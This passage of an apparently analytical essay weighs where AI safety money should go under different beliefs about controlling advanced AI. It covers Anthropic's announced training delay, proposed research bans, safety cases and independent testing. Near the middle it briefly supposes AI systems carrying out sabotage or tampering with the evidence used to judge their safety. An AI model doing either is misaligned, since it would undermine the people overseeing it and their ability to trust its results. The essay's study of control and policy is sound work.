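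On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei says in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) that he may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects continue in the meantime.

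Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained leading model to make later models more capable. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Developers could still use the model for safety work during that time.

These steps are small compared with the slowdown Amodei described in September. Six weeks is about an eighth of a year, and 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants the law to require. He also presents them as experiments, not permanent commitments. But he points out that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, so six weeks could be a large part of a lead. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors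 did not seem to mind. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the fear that markets will punish any company that slows down.

### Counting people and counting money

Anthropic also moved staff. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees had already switched to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following. These figures are for staff rather than spending, and they cover more than safety research. Some of these people will be protecting the company's models from theft, which would be necessary even if the models were perfectly aligned. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

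A hundred people working for a year would add about 1% to all the AI safety work done so far, based on the earlier estimate. That is a small increase for the field, but a large one to come from a single company's decision.

The headcount leaves out policy work and work funded by governments and charities, so it can't show whether technical research or policy is more underfunded. Any total for the field would also depend on what it included. Counting company security teams, for example, would make safety spending look much larger, even though no one would have learned more about how to control a superintelligence.

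### Study the limits of control, or ban the research

Someone who accepts Yampolskiy's case that nobody can control advanced AI would fund technical research that shows where control fails, and policy work that slows development. Yampolskiy found little research on whether control is possible, so even a small grant might add a lot. The work would be useful even if he is wrong. A serious attempt to prove that control is impossible could fail at a specific step, and researchers would then know where to look for a solution.

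Such a funder might also support a law that forbids stronger systems until somebody proves them safe. If proof is impossible, the law would ban those systems permanently, even if the politicians who voted for it expected a solution within a few years. People who are confident that control is impossible may see this as an advantage, because the law would produce the result they think is right before anyone had settled whether control is possible. For everyone else, the law's merit depends largely on its wording. Nobody can prove that today's large models never do harm, so requiring such proof would rule out even the firm's coding agent on its sealed machine. A law that required good evidence of low risk would allow the agent and might still rule out a superintelligence.

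Yudkowsky and Soares would go further and make some research illegal. In *Why a research ban?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that controls on computer chips will not be enough if algorithms keep improving. One paper in 2017 made today's language models practical. If another breakthrough let people train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, governments would have to watch far more people, and their controls would fail sooner.

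Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking in private. They expect a ban on publishing new AI algorithms to deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, and would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. The percentage is a guess, but the ban doesn't have to be perfect to slow research a great deal.

They don't know whether AI systems are one breakthrough or five from being able to build smarter AI. Suppose each breakthrough takes a year at today's speed and a ban makes research ten times slower. The ban would then turn five years into fifty if five breakthroughs remain, or one year into ten if only one does. Either way people get more time, so a funder who supports the ban should also pay for work that would use that time well. That could include alignment research, although it would be hard to separate from the research the ban covers,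 as RLHF shows.

Amodei (2026) opposes a ban or a pause, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wishes Amodei would say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included every relevant country. If he would, his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is mostly about enforcement, and funding ways to verify an agreement could narrow it. If he wouldn't, the disagreement is about whether AI can be built safely, and better treaties would not change his mind.

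### Manage the risk, or demand evidence first

Amodei thinks developers can change the size of the risk through how carefully they train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He accepts that the risk will never be zero but thinks the right choices can make it very small. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect much less of AI than he does, would also rely on familiar methods of managing risk. On this view, the money should go to alignment, monitoring, security and incident reporting.

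thezvi grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. His complaint is that Amodei asserts that the same will hold for much stronger systems without arguing for it. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But thezvi sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find this out. The promise is worth much more if somebody is paying for research that could show Amodei to be wrong.

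Another approach is to put the burden of proof on the developer without first settling how large the risk is. In industries such as nuclear power, operators prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In its policy, Anthropic recommends something similar for the whole AI industry. For example, once companies rely heavily on systems capable of sabotage, a developer should make a strong case that its systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. When AI systems do much of the research behind such arguments, analysts will also have to consider whether the systems have tampered with the evidence.

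On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence and requiring safeguards before systems cross each successive threshold. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, they reason that even a system built to follow instructions could become hard to control once people no longer understand its decisions. They also call for common standards, so that companies that take time over safety don't lose out to faster rivals.

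Amodei's proposed law would similarly let regulators block the training or use of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. He leaves the thresholds to a qualified agency and suggests no values, according to Diario TI. Choosing them may be the hardest part, since Anthropic had trouble deciding whether its own models had passed the old thresholds.

The rule also needs somebody to judge the evidence. thezvi doubts that mandatory reports and audits will have much force, because a determined company could satisfy the letter of the law without revealing much. He adds that the evaluators companies let in do not seem to have received everything an employee would see, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. The rule's value therefore depends on the people who examine the evidence, and they need money, access and the freedom to give an unwelcome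 answer.

### Choices that suit more than one belief

A funder who is unsure about containment can look for work that is useful in several cases. Suppose a specialised project does 10 units of good if one belief is true and none otherwise, while a general project does 4 units whatever is true. The specialised project is the better choice only if the funder is more than 40% confident in that belief. If there are four equally likely beliefs, the specialised project would do 2.5 units on average, well below the general project's 4.

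Independent testing comes closest to being worth funding whatever the answer is. If ordinary precautions are enough, tests can confirm that companies have taken them, and if control is impossible, tests can help to prove it. Companies should not be the only funders. Under Anthropic's own rules, its external reviewers may have no financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. Ways to check that rivals are keeping to an agreed limit are almost as widely useful, because they give researchers more time if the problem is hard and are essential if it cannot be solved. Barriers and monitoring are useful for controlling advanced AI if control is possible, and they would protect people from weaker systems even if it is not.

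In the table, an asterisk marks a choice that appears under at least three of the four beliefs.

| Belief about advanced AI | Where money does most good |
|---|---|
| Ordinary precautions can contain it | Wider use of known barriers and monitoring\*; independent testing to confirm that they work\*; protection against misuse |
| Containment is possible but needs much more research | New kinds of barriers and monitoring\*; independent testing of how well they hold\*; ways to verify agreed limits on development, to gain time\* |
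| Containment will fail, but alignment may succeed | Alignment research, partly by weaker AI systems behind barriers and monitoring\*; independent testing for hidden goals\*; ways to verify agreed limits\* |
| Neither containment nor alignment can succeed | Research that demonstrates the limits of control; independent testing to show when systems approach those limits\*; ways to verify agreed limits or a ban\* |
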